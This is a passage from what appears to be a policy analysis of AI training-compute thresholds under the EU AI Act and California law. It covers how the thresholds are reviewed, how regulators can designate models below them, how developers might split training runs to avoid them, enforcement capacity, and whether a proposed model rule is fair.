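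This procedure is much quicker than passing a new statute, as California would have to do. But Article 51 sets no date for a review, so the Commission could leave an outdated number in place for years. An annual review, which Anthropic favours, at least forces someone to make a decision. Even then, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be only about a twentieth of the largest run after six months, and a fortieth to a fiftieth after a year.

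Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year and lean towards having a permanent expert body conduct them. They would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their estimates of how many models would exceed 10^25 ranged from 25 to 2,007 across three forecast dates between August 2025 and August 2026, which shows how hard it is to plan for a fixed number.

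A formula could adjust the threshold automatically, but developers could influence where it lands. Suppose the threshold is always a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 is covered. If the model's developer then announces a run of 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 and the older model becomes exempt. Erben and colleagues warn that developers might time their disclosures for this reason.

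Ideally, an expert body would review the threshold at least once a year and could raise or lower it. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise it, such as evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless, or better defences against misuse. Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, because training runs typically last two to six months and developers need to plan.

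Changing the threshold gives developers a date around which to split a training run. Suppose the threshold falls from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations on 1 January. A developer finishes one job of 4 × 10^25 operations in December and continues training the model with another job of the same size in January. If the law applied the new threshold only to compute used after that date, neither job would reach the threshold in force at the time. The law should instead compare the model's total compute, 8 × 10^25 operations, with the current threshold whenever someone trains the model further.

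### Reaching below the published line

No review can keep a threshold right for every model, so a regulator also needs the power to designate particular models below it. This power can leave developers unsure whether their models will be covered. The EU limits that uncertainty by publishing the grounds for designation. According to *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using the criteria in the Act's annex. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute.

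A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, it can do so no earlier than six months after the decision. The waiting period in the exit clause comes from this rule.

The model rule would add two protections. The regulator would have to publish its reasons, leaving out anything dangerous. A designation would also create duties only from the day of the decision, so a developer that had relied on the published threshold couldn't be liable for what it did before. The disadvantage is that the AI model may already be on sale by then. Registration reduces the delay, since the regulator hears about a model such as the distilled student before training begins.

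The regulator may not have time to use this power. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, there will be three to nine models above 10^25 operations for each of those staff by the end of 2028. A team that size could read all the registration forms but thoroughly test only a fraction of the models.

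### Is the rule too complicated?

Today's laws define their thresholds in a sentence or two, while the model rule has eight clauses. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of training compute encourages developers to design models that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. The regulator then has to revise the definition, and developers adapt again. Erben and colleagues also consider it impractical to write a separate rule for each training technique.

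That is a good argument against long lists of techniques, and it is why the addition clause covers all training by default. The small-jobs clause exempts compute by quantity, whatever its purpose. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting even safety training, because it's hard to distinguish from training that makes a model more capable.

Few developers would need to read all eight clauses. A developer whose models all stay below 10^24 operations, which would have cost about $700,000 in 2024, could stop reading at that figure. A legislature that wanted a shorter statute could keep the most important clauses, those on the model, addition and the developer, and leave the rest to guidance. The avoidance clause is the easiest to drop.

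The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk systems suggest an even shorter version, in which the law would require the regulator to assess a divided training run as a whole. That one sentence would cover all three forms of splitting in the test cases. But a start-up couldn't tell from it whether adapting an open model made the start-up responsible for the whole compute total, so the details would have to appear elsewhere.

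### Is it fair to honest developers?

The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of $2 billion, 3 per cent is $60 million. A one-in-ten chance of paying that has an expected cost of $6 million, more than the $5 million that the developer in the earlier example saved by splitting. A fine that large should discourage splitting, but if the rule is unclear, a developer could also face it for an honest mistake.

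The model rule is clearest where it depends on numbers and saved models. The terms "common plan" and "main purpose" are less certain, and no drafting will make them precise. The law could let a developer describe an arrangement to the regulator in advance and get a binding answer within, say, 30 days. It could also accept honest estimates within a margin of error, as the Commission's guidelines do.

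CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. But it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its formal powers took effect, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The records clause is therefore some protection for an honest developer as well as a burden, because a developer that has recorded its saved models during training can answer such a request much more easily than one that has to reconstruct two years of training.

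### Has anyone split a training run to avoid a rule?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a developer splitting a training run to avoid a compute threshold. In 2025, Erben and colleagues found no evidence that hiding compute by combining separately trained models would become common. A sceptic could reasonably ask why lawmakers should write eight clauses to prevent splitting.

The lack of cases is weak evidence, however, because there has been little reason to split and little chance of detecting it. California's law has been in force only since January 2026, and the Commission couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until August of that year. The main laws also count compute by model, so the simplest kind of splitting wouldn't help a developer. And a regulator that receives no reports on smaller jobs wouldn't see a successfully split run.

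The sceptic's argument is stronger against some clauses than others. The clauses on the model, addition and the developer mostly set out how to count compute, so they burden honest developers very little if nobody ever splits a run. They are also the hardest to add later, because splitting can happen quickly. The Japanese companies that divided to save tax did most of the dividing within a year and a half. It therefore makes sense to enact these clauses now.

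Records and registration cost more, but developers already hold most of the information, and regulators could use it for other purposes. The argument is strongest against measures that would burden thousands of customers who don't train large models, such as inspecting everyone who rents 1,100 chips. A legislature could reasonably wait to fund such measures until there is a confirmed case of splitting or a trial shows that inspectors can find split runs.
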